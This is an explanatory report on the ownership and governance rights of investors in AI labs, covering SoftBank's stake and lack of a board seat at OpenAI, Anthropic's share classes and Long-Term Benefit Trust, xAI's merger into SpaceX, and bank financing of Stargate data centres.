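On 31 March 2025 SoftBank agreed to invest up to $40 billion more in OpenAI, of which it could pass up to $10 billion to co-investors. The lawyers wrote a special contract, a "convertible interest right", that set out each side's rights and restrictions, according to *How We Did It* by the law firm Morrison Foerster. SoftBank paid $7.5 billion in April 2025 and $22.5 billion that December, which raised its stake to about 11%, according to its *Completion of Additional $22.5 Billion Investment in OpenAI* (2025). Co-investors put in another $11 billion, TechInformed reported.

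| Date | SoftBank paid | What the payment depended on | Stake afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| From Sept 2024 | $4.6bn | purchases outside the two large deals | not stated |
| April 2025 | $7.5bn | first part of the March 2025 deal | not stated |
| 26 Dec 2025 | $22.5bn | OpenAI's restructuring | about 11% |
| 1 April 2026 | $10bn | customary closing conditions | not stated |
| 1 July 2026 | $10bn | customary closing conditions | not stated |
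| 1 Oct 2026 | $10bn | customary closing conditions | about 13% |

The $4.6 billion is the $34.6 billion SoftBank had invested by February 2026 minus its two payments under the 2025 deal.

### Seats, votes and vetoes

SoftBank has no director at OpenAI. OpenAI's *Our structure* lists the eight directors of the OpenAI Foundation, the non-profit, after the October 2025 restructuring: Bret Taylor (the chair), Adam D'Angelo, Sue Desmond-Hellmann, Zico Kolter, Paul Nakasone, Adebayo Ogunlesi, Nicole Seligman and Sam Altman, the chief executive. All but Kolter also joined the board of OpenAI Group, the company in which investors hold shares. None of the eight worked for SoftBank.

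SoftBank does not seem to have a board observer either. In May 2026 SoftBank insiders told reporters they were uneasy that the firm had neither a board seat nor observer rights, according to Particle (2026), a news aggregator. This is weaker evidence than a filing, because the insiders were anonymous and Particle was summarising other outlets' reporting, but it agrees with OpenAI's own list, on which Kolter was the only observer.

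SoftBank has not disclosed whether it can veto any of OpenAI's decisions. Its February 2026 announcement covered the price, the instalments, the class of share and the accounting, but not votes, consent rights or access to information. Investors normally agree such rights in separate contracts that a private company need not publish. SoftBank almost certainly receives OpenAI's accounts, since it must value the stake every quarter. No public information suggests that it also receives safety test results.

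If the buyers of OpenAI's 2026 shares can veto a sale of the company by majority vote, SoftBank has about a quarter of the votes, because it bought $30 billion of the $122 billion in shares. Nvidia also has about a quarter, and Amazon, with $50 billion, has about two-fifths. SoftBank and Nvidia together would fall just short of half, so SoftBank could not block a sale without Amazon or several of the smaller investors. The veto would normally end if OpenAI went public.

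Delaware law gives OpenAI's shareholders some rights beyond those in their contracts. They may ask to inspect certain company records for a proper purpose, although private companies often get investors to waive this right. Holders of at least 2% of a public benefit corporation, such as OpenAI, may also sue if the directors fail to weigh its public purpose against profit. SoftBank has more than enough shares to sue alone, but OpenAI's share price supports SoftBank's own finances, so the right to sue is much less useful to it than to a small fund with no debt.

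### What SoftBank's accounts reveal

SoftBank revalues its OpenAI shares every quarter because it classifies them as financial assets "measured at fair value through profit or loss". If the stake, valued at $99.6 billion on 30 September, lost 10% of its value, SoftBank would report a loss of about $10 billion without losing any cash.

This doesn't necessarily mean that SoftBank has no say at OpenAI. Under international accounting rules, an investor has "significant influence" if it can take part in a company's financial and operating decisions without controlling them. An investor with 20% or more of the votes is presumed to have it, and one with less is presumed not to unless it can clearly show otherwise. Evidence can include a board seat, large transactions between the two companies or an exchange of managers. An investor with significant influence normally uses the equity method, reporting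 its share of the company's profit or loss. For example, if OpenAI lost a hypothetical $20 billion in a year, a 13% shareholder using this method would report a loss of $2.6 billion, even if the shares had doubled in price.

The accounting rules make an exception for venture capital funds and similar investors, which may use fair value even for companies they influence. SoftBank bought its OpenAI shares through such a fund, Vision Fund 2, so its use of fair value doesn't show whether it has influence over OpenAI. The lack of a SoftBank director on OpenAI's board is better evidence on that question.

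SoftBank's stake matters slightly less for access to OpenAI's managers because SoftBank is also a large customer and business partner, and could get a meeting without being a shareholder. The two companies own a joint venture, SB OAI Japan, which offers OpenAI's technology to Japanese businesses, and they are partners in the Stargate data-centre project. When it launched the joint venture, SoftBank said its own staff had built about 2.5 million custom versions of ChatGPT.

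### Who appoints and removes OpenAI's directors

The Foundation controls OpenAI Group through a special class of shares, Class N common stock. Its board alone appoints the Group's directors for as long as the Foundation holds that stock, under a memorandum that OpenAI signed with the California Attorney General (2025). The Foundation can also remove directors at any time, and only its own board can decide to give up the Class N stock. Its control does not depend on the size of its stake, which was 26% when the restructuring closed, slightly less than Microsoft's 27%.

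The Foundation also holds the kind of consent rights that SoftBank may lack. OpenAI Group needs its written approval to:

- change the company's mission or its governance guidelines;
- sell the company or its main assets;
- issue more Class N stock;
- create other shares that vote on electing directors, apart from some uses of a class called Class B;
- change its certificate of incorporation or bylaws in a way that singles out the Class N holder for harm.

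A fund that wanted to buy the right to elect a director would first have to persuade the Foundation to create that right. The Foundation must give California's attorney general at least 21 days' notice before it agrees to a change of control, a change of mission or a weakening of its own rights.

Other shareholders can act against a director only through a two-thirds shareholder vote to remove them, and without the Foundation they cannot remove more than a third of the board in any twelve months. This is according to *Statement on OpenAI’s Restructuring* (2025) by Not For Private Gain, a group of campaigners who had fought OpenAI's original plan. They reviewed its certificate of incorporation, the founding document it filed in Delaware.

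The two-thirds vote needed to remove a director is hard to reach. In October 2025 everyone except the Foundation owned 74% of the shares, so without the Foundation, holders of nine-tenths of those shares would have had to vote together (66.7 ÷ 74). The 2026 funding round should have diluted the Foundation to about 22% (26 × 730 ÷ 852). If the Foundation and SoftBank both voted to keep a director, the remaining shareholders would have about 65%, just under two-thirds. SoftBank may therefore be able to protect a director whom the Foundation also supports, but its 13% is far too small to remove one. These figures assume one vote per share. The certificate divides OpenAI's stock into several classes and restricts ownership, according to Donovan's *OpenAI Officially Forms Delaware Public Benefit Corporation*, so the real count may differ.

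Even a successful vote would change little, because on a board of seven the shareholders could remove only two directors in a year, and the Foundation would choose the replacements.

The Group's directors decide whether to dismiss Altman. Under bylaws adopted in October 2025, two-thirds of the directors who are not employees must vote for it, whereas a simple majority of the non-profit's board used to be enough, according to Shopifreaks' *OpenAI changed its bylaws in 2025 to make it harder to fire* (2026). The article reports an analysis by David Schizer, a Columbia law professor who testified for Elon Musk in his lawsuit against OpenAI. The change may matter less than it sounds, because the board of October 2025 had six directors who were not employees, and both two-thirds and a simple majority of six require four votes. With five such directors, dismissal would take four votes instead of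 three. The Foundation could in any case replace directors who refused to act.

### Safety decisions

OpenAI accepted much of this structure under pressure from the attorneys general of Delaware and California, Kathy Jennings and Rob Bonta, who did not need to own shares to exert it. Delaware law makes its attorney general the representative of a non-profit's beneficiaries, who in OpenAI's case are "all of humanity", according to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025). The law gives foreign governments no such role, even though their citizens are among the beneficiaries.

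In an ordinary public benefit corporation, directors balance shareholders' financial interests, the company's public purpose and the interests of people it affects. Jennings and Bonta got a stricter rule for OpenAI. On safety and security issues, the Group's directors must consider only the mission, not shareholders' financial interests.

If the board were considering delaying a model for safety reasons, the directors would have to disregard any argument from SoftBank that the delay would reduce the value of its shares. They could agree to a SoftBank request for more testing, but only because the mission called for it. Despite SoftBank's 13% stake, its views should count no more than an equally persuasive letter from an outside researcher. The rule does not cover lobbying, an omission that Not For Private Gain criticised, and it probably does not cover the choice of countries for data centres.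 On those subjects, the directors may still take SoftBank's interests into account.

The power to stop a release belongs to the Safety and Security Committee, which is part of the Foundation's board. The committee reviews how OpenAI develops and deploys models, can require the company to reduce a risk, and can halt a release even when OpenAI's own risk thresholds would allow it. The California memorandum also calls for a contract between the Foundation and the Group that gives the committee the right to approve safety decisions. Neither state's published terms mention stopping a training run, though the committee might claim that power because it oversees model development.

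Kolter, who chairs the non-profit committee, may attend every meeting of the Group's board and its committees, and he receives whatever the directors receive, including material on safety. OpenAI gave this access to him, but a government that wanted early warning of a dangerous model would want its fund to have it.

When the restructuring took effect, every Foundation director except Kolter also sat on the Group's board, and OpenAI had a year to make one more of them a director of the Foundation alone. Most of the directors who are supposed to supervise the company for the public's benefit therefore also run it for its shareholders. The campaigner Robert Weissman told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) that the non-profit's control "is illusory", because there was no evidence that it had ever imposed its values on the business.

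Not For Private Gain raised two further problems. OpenAI had not published the September 2024 board resolution that fully describes the committee's powers, and the Foundation has a warrant that gives it more shares if OpenAI's share price rises at least tenfold over 15 years, which may give it a reason to prefer speed. Still, one of the campaigners, former OpenAI employee Page Hedley, called the mission-only rule and the committee's power to halt releases "silver linings", according to Obsolete's *The End of OpenAI’s Nonprofit Era*.

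### The condition in the 2025 deal

In March 2025, SoftBank promised to invest in OpenAI in two parts. The second part would be up to $30 billion if OpenAI Global completed "a recapitalization of its economic waterfall" by the end of the year or, in some circumstances, early in 2026, and $10 billion if it didn't, according to SoftBank's *Announcement Regarding Follow-on Investments in OpenAI*.

A waterfall is the order in which a company's profits go to its backers. Suppose an investor put $1 billion into OpenAI under a cap of ten times its money, and its share of the profits before the cap came to $50 billion. Under the old waterfall, the investor would keep $10 billion and the non-profit would get $40 billion. With ordinary shares, the investor would keep all $50 billion, so an investor who expected OpenAI to become enormously valuable would want the caps removed. These figures are hypothetical,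 and OpenAI had not disclosed its latest caps when the restructuring closed.

OpenAI removed its caps on investors' profits in October 2025. The non-profit received its 26% stake and the warrant in place of its claim on profits above the caps. SoftBank made its full payment two months later.

There is a good case that the condition changed OpenAI's direction. If OpenAI had kept the caps, it would have lost up to half of the $40 billion. The condition also set a deadline while the attorneys general were still reviewing the plan and could have gone to court to stop it. Any director who thought the non-profit should keep its claim on exceptional profits had to explain why that claim was worth giving up to $20 billion now. OpenAI became more like an ordinary business. Verfassungsblog (2026), a site for legal scholars, described the new company as a conventional form with no limit on what investors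 can earn.

But OpenAI had planned the change before SoftBank made it a condition. After news that OpenAI intended to convert, Jennings opened her review on 9 October 2024, nearly six months before the SoftBank deal. In December 2024 OpenAI proposed that a public benefit corporation run the business while the non-profit took up charity work in health care, education and science. This proposal went further than SoftBank's published condition, which concerned only the division of profits.

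OpenAI's interest in a commercial arm goes back to at least 2017. Musk testified that he had read only the headline of a term sheet that Altman sent him that August, which described a for-profit company overseen by the non-profit, according to The Star's *Musk testifies he did not read 'fine print' about OpenAI becoming for-profit* (2026). That company resembles the subsidiary that OpenAI created in 2019, which capped investors' returns, so the term sheet shows that the founders were willing to have a business but not whether they wanted to pay investors without limit. Musk lost the case, according to KTVU's *Live updates*, but his claims were about promises made to him, so the verdict did not settle how much SoftBank's money had mattered.

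The two accounts overlap. OpenAI says the new structure allows it to raise capital, so it may have wanted the change because it expected investors like SoftBank to ask for it. That would be the kind of influence Amodei described to his staff, exerted through the prospect of future money. On the condition itself, the evidence best supports a narrower conclusion, that OpenAI had already chosen to restructure and the condition made it more expensive to delay and very expensive to change its mind.

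In May 2025, about five weeks after the deal, OpenAI dropped its plan to end the non-profit's control. OpenAI (2025) told California's attorney general in a letter that the non-profit's board had decided to keep control after talks with civic leaders and both attorneys general. SoftBank still paid in full, so either it did not object or its contract gave it no grounds to withhold the money. SoftBank had used its investment to change who received the profits, and the two attorneys general secured the terms on safety.

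### What Microsoft obtained

Microsoft's rights suggest how much an investor can get from OpenAI in favourable circumstances. Microsoft invested early, in 2019, and supplied the cloud computing OpenAI used to train its models. When OpenAI restructured, Microsoft kept a stake of about 27%, worth $135 billion, and secured access to OpenAI's models until 2032, including any that reach human-level intelligence, according to Transformer's *What you need to know about the OpenAI restructure*.

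Microsoft also had commercial rights under the October 2025 agreement. It kept a share of OpenAI's revenue until OpenAI declared that it had built artificial general intelligence (AGI), according to Fintool, a site for investors. Until then, businesses could build OpenAI's models into their own software only through Azure, Microsoft's cloud service. In return, OpenAI could develop some products with other companies and run its other services on any cloud. SoftBank has disclosed no comparable licence to OpenAI's technology. Its joint venture lets it sell OpenAI's products, which is a much weaker position than having a right to use the models whatever happens to the partnership.

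Microsoft had less success with the board. Gizmodo reported that OpenAI promised it a non-voting seat after the crisis over Sam Altman's dismissal in November 2023, and Microsoft gave the seat up in July 2024. It had no seat when the board dismissed Altman, yet Verfassungsblog attributes his reinstatement to the company's pressure. Microsoft had that influence because OpenAI needed it, and SoftBank could have similar influence only while OpenAI would struggle to replace its money.

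None of the Microsoft rights made public in 2025 gave it a say over whether a model was safe to release, and one of them may make it harder for OpenAI to be cautious. Microsoft's earlier licence excluded AGI, so OpenAI could have built AGI and decided not to sell it. Not For Private Gain pointed out that the 2025 agreement removed this exclusion. By bargaining hard for access to the technology, Microsoft left OpenAI less free to withhold it. If SoftBank had the leverage to obtain a similar licence, Japan might gain better access to advanced AI, but OpenAI would have one more partner expecting to receive the technology.

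## What foreign funds hold at Anthropic and xAI

Foreign funds that bought into Anthropic have less say there than their shareholdings suggest. A fund that owned 2% of the company as ordinary listed stock would have about 1.8% of the general shareholder vote, which the founders can win alone. That vote decides only three of the seven directors, and a trust with no financial stake chooses the other four. Outsiders can check Anthropic's rules more easily than OpenAI's, because Anthropic had to file a prospectus with the American securities regulator before it listed.

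### The five classes of share

| Class | Who holds it | Vote on general matters | Claim on profits |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | public investors and founders | one vote per share, 49.9% in total | yes |
| N | mainly business partners, such as Amazon and Google | none | same as Class A |
| T | Long-Term Benefit Trust (one share) | none, but it elects four of the seven directors | none |
| F | a company owned by the seven co-founders (one share) | 50.1% | none |
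| E | employees other than the co-founders | only on certain limited matters | none |

Class A is the stock that trades on Nasdaq. Anthropic sold it at $83 a share and expected trading to start on 19 November, according to NDTV Profit's *Anthropic Share Price* (2026). Class A shares together never carry more than 49.9% of the general vote, however many Anthropic issues. Anthropic told buyers in the prospectus that they "generally will not be able to affect the outcome of any matter" put to shareholders, according to Lichtenberg's *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (2026).

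Class N shares earn the same as Class A shares but have no vote except where the law requires one. Amazon and Google, Anthropic's two largest outside shareholders, hold Class N. They own 14.6% and 13.4% of the company, according to Zinner, so together they hold more than a quarter of its stock but cannot vote it on general matters. Taiwan's TSMC Partners also received Class N shares when it joined November's private sale. Class N shares generally become Class A when sold to an unaffiliated buyer, so a pension fund that bought TSMC's shares could generally vote them.

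The Long-Term Benefit Trust holds the single Class T share and uses it to elect and remove most of the directors. The share has no expiry date.

The single Class F share belongs to Founder LLC, whose members are Dario and Daniela Amodei, Tom Brown, Jack Clark, Jared Kaplan, Sam McCandlish and Christopher Olah. New shares cannot dilute its 50.1% of the general vote. Each founder has one vote inside the LLC, so any four of the seven decide how it votes, as Protos' *Anthropic IPO Live* pointed out. Lichtenberg adds that founders could give away 98% of their own shares and keep their votes in the LLC, so they would keep them after giving away the 80% that all seven have pledged. The Class F share disappears once the LLC has had fewer than three founders for 90 days. If three were left, two of them could control a majority of the general vote.

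Class E votes on few matters, but Mowshowitz interprets the prospectus to mean that the founders and employees together can overrule the Trust. That would make Class E a check on the Trust, which elects most of the board.

### What a 2% shareholder can decide

Freedom Bunker's blog post *Anthropic IPO Prices At $83, Raises A Record $107 Billion* (2026) calculates from the filing that Anthropic had about 13.2 billion shares after the offering. A fund that owned 2% of the company, all in Class A shares, would hold about 264 million shares, worth about $21.9 billion at the $83 offer price.

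Only the Class A shares count in the general vote. Each founder kept about 238 million, or 3.2% of the class, according to Financial Express (2026), an Indian business newspaper. That implies a class of roughly 7.4 billion shares (238 million ÷ 0.032). The fund's 264 million shares are about 3.6% of Class A, which gives it about 1.8% of the general vote (3.6% × 49.9%).

| Seats on the board | Who elects them | The fund's part of that vote |
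|---|---|---|
| 3 | Class F (50.1%) and Class A (49.9%) | about 1.8% |
| 4 | the Trust, through Class T | none |

The founders also own Class A shares, which together carry about 11% of the general vote (7 × 1.6%). Their Class F shares bring the total to about 61%, so they could elect a candidate to one of the three seats even if every outside shareholder objected. Shareholder proposals go to the same vote, so a fund's proposal for independent safety audits could fail even if every other outside investor backed it.

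The fund's vote would count for more if no majority of the founders agreed on how to use the Class F share. The share's 50.1% of the vote would then be split in the same proportions as the Class A votes, doubling the fund's influence to about 3.6%. Seven founders would produce a majority on any yes-or-no question unless somebody abstained, but six could tie.

The fund would also have about 3.6% of the general vote if the Class F share disappeared. Shareholders would then decide the three seats for the first time. Anthropic's board would divide into three groups of directors serving three-year terms, as Reuters reported in The Standard (2026), so only some of the seats would come up for election each year. The Trust would still elect a majority of the board.

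A large sale by a supplier would reduce the fund's vote. If Amazon sold its entire holding to unrelated investors, some 1.9 billion non-voting shares would become Class A. The class would still have 49.9% of the vote, but spread over about 9.3 billion shares, so the fund's vote would fall from 1.8% to 1.4% without the fund selling anything.

Among foreign investors, GIC's stake is the easiest to estimate. By Bloomberg's figures, its holding was worth $15 billion at the listing price, which comes to about 181 million shares. If they are all Class A, GIC has roughly 1.2% of the general vote, less than any founder has through their own Class A shares.

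### What the funds held before the listing

While Anthropic was private, investors in its rounds would normally have signed several contracts alongside the share purchase. In the United States, these usually include an investors' rights agreement, which gives larger shareholders information rights, the chance to buy into later rounds in proportion to their stake, and registration rights, which let them make the company register their shares for public sale. A voting agreement commits those who sign it to elect directors nominated by agreed parties, and often to support a sale of the company once a set majority approves it. A third contract lets investors sell some of their own shares when a founder sells. These terms are customary, and a particular fund may have received more or less.

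GIC probably had more room to negotiate than Temasek, Ontario Teachers' or the Qatar Investment Authority (QIA), which joined rounds that others led. GIC co-led the May 2026 round with Capital Group, Coatue, D1 Capital Partners, ICONIQ and XN, according to the announcement on its website, so it would have had to share any bargaining power with them and the lead investors. None of the four funds has announced a director at Anthropic.

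QIA's reasons for investing seem to have been commercial. Semafor's *Qatar invests in Anthropic's record $13B funding round* (2025) cites a person familiar with the deal, who said the fund saw Anthropic as a leader in AI for businesses and coding. The person also said the fund regards large language models as infrastructure, like cloud computing or mobile networks. An investor with those reasons would want good financial statements and the right to buy more shares, which the standard contracts provide. It would have had little reason to use its bargaining power to get safety information.

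Most of these contractual rights usually end when a company lists, as do preferred shareholders' special rights. Registration rights usually last a few years longer because they help holders sell their shares. GIC and the others would therefore have lost access to private financial accounts and any veto they shared with other preferred shareholders. They would instead have received the quarterly reports that every shareholder gets.

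Listing also made it harder for Anthropic to favour an investor privately. Under Regulation FD, an American rule, a listed company may not give important unpublished news to selected shareholders unless they agree to keep it confidential. A fund that accepted early news of a model under such an agreement could not legally trade the shares until the news came out. The early briefings that the influence view predicts should therefore be rarer now, or at least more formal. But the rule covers only the disclosure of such news, and does not stop a fund from lobbying Anthropic.

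Investors may have lost the power to change the Trust. Before the listing, a large enough majority of stockholders could do so by amending Anthropic's charter, according to *Anthropic's Certificate of Incorporation*, a post on the forum LessWrong. Such an amendment also needed approval from at least 75% of the board, or four of its five directors. The Trust had elected three of the five, so at least two of them would have had to agree. The post also raises the concern that changes to the separate trust agreement might weaken the Trust.

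Foreign funds with 1% or 2% could not have reached the stockholder threshold for overruling the Trust on their own, but they could have joined a coalition that did. If Mowshowitz is right about the new rules, only the founders and employees now have that power.

The 2023 trust agreement also let groups of stockholders enforce the Trust's terms if they had owned a large enough share of the company for long enough. Pension and sovereign funds that cared about Anthropic's mission might have found this useful, since it would have let them act together if the trustees stopped doing their job. Only the agreement specified the required stake and holding period, so outsiders could not tell whether a few foreign funds would qualify.

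The funds never had a chance of a board majority at Anthropic. *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2023) describes how Anthropic's lawyers designed the Trust in 2023 to elect a gradually increasing number of directors. QIA, GIC and Ontario Teachers' first invested two years later. The Trust gained the right to elect four directors in February 2026, before GIC co-led its second round and before Temasek appeared among the named investors, so anyone who invested in May knew who would choose the board.

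In return, going public lets the funds sell their shares once any lock-up expires, and makes it easier for them to sue. Those that bought in May paid $58.90 a share, adjusted for a later share split, according to Freedom Bunker, so they were 41% ahead at the offer price six months later. To sue a private public benefit corporation such as OpenAI for neglecting its public purpose, investors need 2% of its shares. In a listed one, they need 2% or $2 million of stock, whichever is less, and $2 million is about 24,000 Anthropic shares at the offer price.

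A lawsuit would still be hard to win. If the directors were informed and had no personal interest in the decision, Delaware law protects them unless no person of ordinary, sound judgment would have approved it. A board that released a model after reading its safety tests would nearly always be protected. The lawsuit is more useful for making directors write down their reasons.

Large investment managers must report their listed American shares to the regulator within 45 days of the end of each quarter. The reports for the last quarter of 2026, due in mid-February 2027, should show how many Class A shares GIC, Temasek and the other funds own, but they will not reveal any private agreements.

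### The case for keeping investors out

Anthropic's supporters can defend all this as protection for safety decisions. Anthropic warned in the prospectus that its structure might lead it to act against shareholders' financial interests, even over the long term. NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* explains that the company might delay or abandon an opportunity, which would hurt the share price. Managers who expect shareholders to punish them for a delay will be less willing to order one, but a founder group with 50.1% of the vote does not have to worry about losing the next election.

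The defence is stronger because of who the other shareholders are. Without Class N and Class F, Amazon and Google would have 28% of the votes between them, and both earn money when Anthropic uses more computing power. In a company with many small shareholders who don't vote, 28% can come close to control. The structure also addresses the worry about Gulf money that Dario Amodei described to his staff. A state fund could buy 10% of Anthropic's stock on Nasdaq and still be unable to elect a director. The Next Web's *Anthropic is preparing supervoting shares for its founders before the IPO* describes the design as leaving power with the founders and the Trust, whoever buys the most stock.

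But a rule that stops shareholders from hurrying the company also stops them from slowing it down. A pension fund invested across the whole economy has good reason to fear an AI disaster, but it gets no more say than a hedge fund that wants faster releases. The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’* compares Anthropic with Meta, whose founder Mark Zuckerberg also has extra votes. Meta agreed in August 2026 to pay up to $18 billion over children's safety, after years of resisting activist shareholders who raised the subject at its annual meetings. Those shareholders wanted more caution than Zuckerberg did, and the voting structure protected him.

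Anthropic's founders have made stronger public commitments to safety than Zuckerberg did, but they also have a large financial interest in the company. Each kept a holding worth almost $20 billion at the offer price, and would still have a fifth of that, about $4 billion, after the promised donations. Their judgement may also be wrong. Mowshowitz thinks Anthropic's prospectus played down both the danger and the company's willingness to make real sacrifices for safety. If he is right, the founders could use their voting majority to continue at speed as easily as to stop, and the investors who bought shares could not outvote them.

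The disagreement is over which shareholders would use the votes. If Anthropic gave every share one vote, Amazon and Google would gain far more power than GIC or Ontario Teachers', so shareholders as a group would probably favour growth. If so, the founders' majority is safer as long as the founders stay careful, but nobody outside can correct them if they change. Anthropic's Class E shares carry votes on only a few subjects, and the company could have offered outside investors a similarly limited vote, for example on keeping independent evaluators.

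Investors have not insisted on equal votes. The offering drew orders for nearly seven times the shares available, according to NDTV Profit. Lichtenberg cites figures from Jay Ritter, a finance professor at the University of Florida, that 15 of the 31 technology companies that listed in the United States in 2025 had more than one class of share. Since 1980, technology companies with two classes have beaten comparable stocks by about 19 percentage points over their first three years, while those with a single class trailed by 2.4 points. Ritter's figures help explain why a fund with a duty to earn returns would buy shares with fewer votes, though they don't prove that giving shareholders less power causes good returns, since strong companies are better able to demand unequal votes.

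Anthropic's directors must weigh shareholders' financial interests alongside the company's purpose of developing AI responsibly for humanity's long-term benefit, even in safety decisions. OpenAI's directors may consider only the mission when they make safety decisions. If GIC told both companies that delaying a model would cost it $1 billion, Anthropic's directors could take that loss into account in a safety decision and OpenAI's could not, though GIC could not force either board to agree with it.

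### How independent the Trust is

If shareholders cannot correct the founders, the Trust has to. It cannot dismiss Anthropic's chief executive directly, but it elects four of the seven directors, who could vote to replace him. It can also remove directors. The trustees do not sit on Anthropic's board, whereas most of OpenAI's Foundation directors also sit on OpenAI Group's board.

Zinner reports that one of the Trust's four board seats requires an additional approval, which makes the Trust's control of that seat less secure than its control of the other three. If whoever gives the approval could withhold it indefinitely, the Trust would be sure of only three of the seven directors, one short of a majority.

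Serving trustees choose new ones by majority vote, and outsiders, including shareholders, have no say. The trustees must first notify the board's nominating and governance committee, and Anthropic is using an exemption from Nasdaq's rules to put Daniela Amodei, its president and a founder, on that committee. The notice requirement doesn't let the committee block a choice, but it gives Amodei, a member of the management that the Trust is meant to supervise, an early chance to object. Trustees serve one-year terms that can be renewed without limit, so a trustee who wants to stay has to remain acceptable to the others every year.

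Mowshowitz worries instead that the Trust looks like a body for good governance rather than for AI safety. Four of its five seats were filled in October, and the members' backgrounds support him. The chair, Neil "Buddy" Shah, runs the Clinton Health Access Initiative, a global health charity. Richard Fontaine heads a national security think tank and once advised Senator John McCain. Ben Bernanke chaired the US Federal Reserve. Christopher Stubbs is a Harvard physicist and a member of JASON, a group of scientists that advises the American government. All four have experience of serious institutions, and Stubbs could certainly follow a technical argument, but none made a career in AI safety.

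Anthropic's trustees are financially independent of its shareholders, but three of the four have held American public office, advised a senator or advised the government on security. This suggests that in a dispute between American and foreign interests, such as over who gets a powerful model first, they would understand the American case better, though they need not do what Washington wants. A middle power such as Singapore or Canada that wanted to influence Anthropic's board might achieve more by suggesting a respected candidate for the empty seat than by buying another 1% of the stock, although the trustees could ignore the suggestion.

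Even if someone who did not share Anthropic's mission got hold of the Class T share, the directors would still have to follow the provisions on the company's public purpose, according to the Reuters report. The founders' and employees' power to overrule the Trust probably matters more than the risk of such a takeover, because they could use it without having to gain control of anything. Whether that power is a weakness depends on whether they or the Trust are more likely to go wrong first. Employees at AI companies have often been the ones to object to decisions on safety grounds, but many at Anthropic now own valuable shares.

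### xAI inside SpaceX

Gulf investors backed xAI early and repeatedly. When xAI raised $6 billion in December 2024, it named the Qatar Investment Authority, Abu Dhabi's MGX, the Oman Investment Authority and Saudi Arabia's Kingdom Holding among its investors. The Qatari fund and MGX invested again in January 2026. A month later SpaceX bought xAI with its own shares.

SpaceX's purchase of xAI reduced whatever influence these investors had. The deal valued SpaceX at $1 trillion and xAI at $250 billion, so a fund that had owned 2% of xAI would have received 0.4% of the combined company (2% × 250 ÷ 1,250). SpaceX diluted such a fund slightly more by selling new shares when it listed in June. Freedom Bunker puts that offering at $75 billion before the underwriters' extra shares.

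Elon Musk holds 85.1% of the votes at SpaceX, so he can outvote all the other shareholders combined. A Gulf fund with a tenth of the remaining votes would have about 1.5% of the total. At Anthropic, the public's votes would decide if the founders disagreed with each other, but this can't happen at SpaceX because Musk alone has a majority.

SpaceX launches rockets and runs a satellite network as well as training AI models, and its foreign shareholders vote on the company as a whole. They cannot elect a separate board for xAI or sell their interest in it while keeping the rest. A fund worried about an xAI model would have to try to persuade Musk or sell its SpaceX shares, most of whose value may be unrelated to the model.

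## Stargate and bank lending to data centres

Unlike shareholders in the labs, who have few votes and cannot ask for their money back, banks have no votes but can demand repayment if a borrower breaks the terms of its loan. Japan's three largest banks, MUFG, Sumitomo Mitsui Banking Corporation (SMBC) and Mizuho, lent SoftBank money to buy OpenAI shares, and MUFG helped finance developers building data centres for OpenAI. These loans give the banks power over SoftBank and the developers. OpenAI itself owes the banks little, so they have little power over the company that makes the safety decisions.

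### What became of the joint venture

OpenAI, SoftBank, MGX and the American cloud company Oracle announced Stargate at the White House in January 2025. According to TelecomTV's *SoftBank Group puts its money where its AI mouth is*, they planned to invest $500 billion in US AI infrastructure by the end of 2028, beginning with about $100 billion. SoftBank was responsible for finance and OpenAI for operations, and Masayoshi Son became chairman. If the venture had worked as planned, a Japanese investor would have chaired the company that built much of OpenAI's computing capacity.

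More than a year after Stargate was announced, the venture had no staff and was developing no data centres, according to three people involved who spoke to The Information, as reported in The Decoder's *Stargate's $500 billion AI infrastructure project reportedly stalls over unresolved disputes*. The partners had argued about who would do what. The Tech Portal's *Funding hurdles and partner frictions slow OpenAI’s $500Bn Stargate ambitions* (2026) adds that they disagreed about who would own the sites in the long run, operate them and bear the financial risk.

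OpenAI then tried to build its own data centres but could not borrow the money. Lenders did not want to finance projects worth billions for a company with heavy losses and an unproven business model, so OpenAI went back to its partners and made a separate deal with each. Oracle agreed in July 2025 to supply 4.5 gigawatts of capacity. SoftBank's deal was a compromise in which its American subsidiary, SB Energy, develops and owns the site, while OpenAI signs a long lease and controls the design.

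No reported decision about any of these sites came from Son's chairmanship. SoftBank has a say, as landlord, at the sites SB Energy owns, but it gave its tenant control of the design. A landlord can decide whether to build and on what terms to let, but it has few decisions left once it has signed a lease for 15 or 20 years.

The lenders' refusal affected OpenAI more than the chairmanship did, since it pushed the company into renting data centres. But the lenders refused because they doubted that OpenAI would repay them. A lab with the same safety record but steady profits would probably have got the loans.

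### Who owns, finances and runs the sites

SoftBank described its own sites at a results briefing on 10 November, reported in Mynavi News' *ソフトバンクG、決算で米欧のAIデータセンター開発計画を説明 OpenAIと最長20年契約* (2026). SB Energy supplies a powered building, and the tenant brings the chips and other computing equipment. At the sites it leases, Oracle runs the computers and sells OpenAI the use of them.

| Site | Owner or developer | Who runs the computers | Finance | State of work |
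|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abilene, Texas | the developer Crusoe and its investors | Oracle, for OpenAI | bank loans and private investors | partly running since 2025 |
| Shackelford County, Texas, and Port Washington, Wisconsin | Vantage Data Centers | Oracle, for OpenAI | bank loans led by JPMorgan and MUFG | construction began in 2025 |
| Milam County, Texas (753 MW) | SB Energy | OpenAI, on a 15-year contract | SoftBank's own money plus outside lenders | under construction in September 2026 |
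| Pike County, Ohio (8 GW) | SB Energy | OpenAI, on a 20-year lease | SoftBank's own money plus outside lenders, with support from Nvidia | preparing for construction in September 2026 |

The Ohio site would be among the largest in the world. *OpenAI leases 10-gigawatt AI data center campus from SoftBank’s SB Energy* (Deutscher, 2026) gives its size as 10 gigawatts, whereas SoftBank's figure of 8 gigawatts covers only the computing equipment. Cooling and other systems probably account for most of the difference.

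SoftBank has reported paying far less than the $500 billion that the partners announced. By the end of September it had paid $9.5 billion in advance for power-generation equipment for American data centres. It then changed its plans and wrote off $2.9 billion of that, and the cost of altering contracts brought its total loss to about $3.7 billion. SoftBank said the loss was unrelated to the Ohio site. Its telecoms subsidiary invested $1 billion in SB Energy between April and June, according to SoftBank Corp.'s *Summary of Earnings*. The equipment payments and this investment equal about 2% of the $500 billion, excluding construction costs and everything that Oracle and the other developers have spent.

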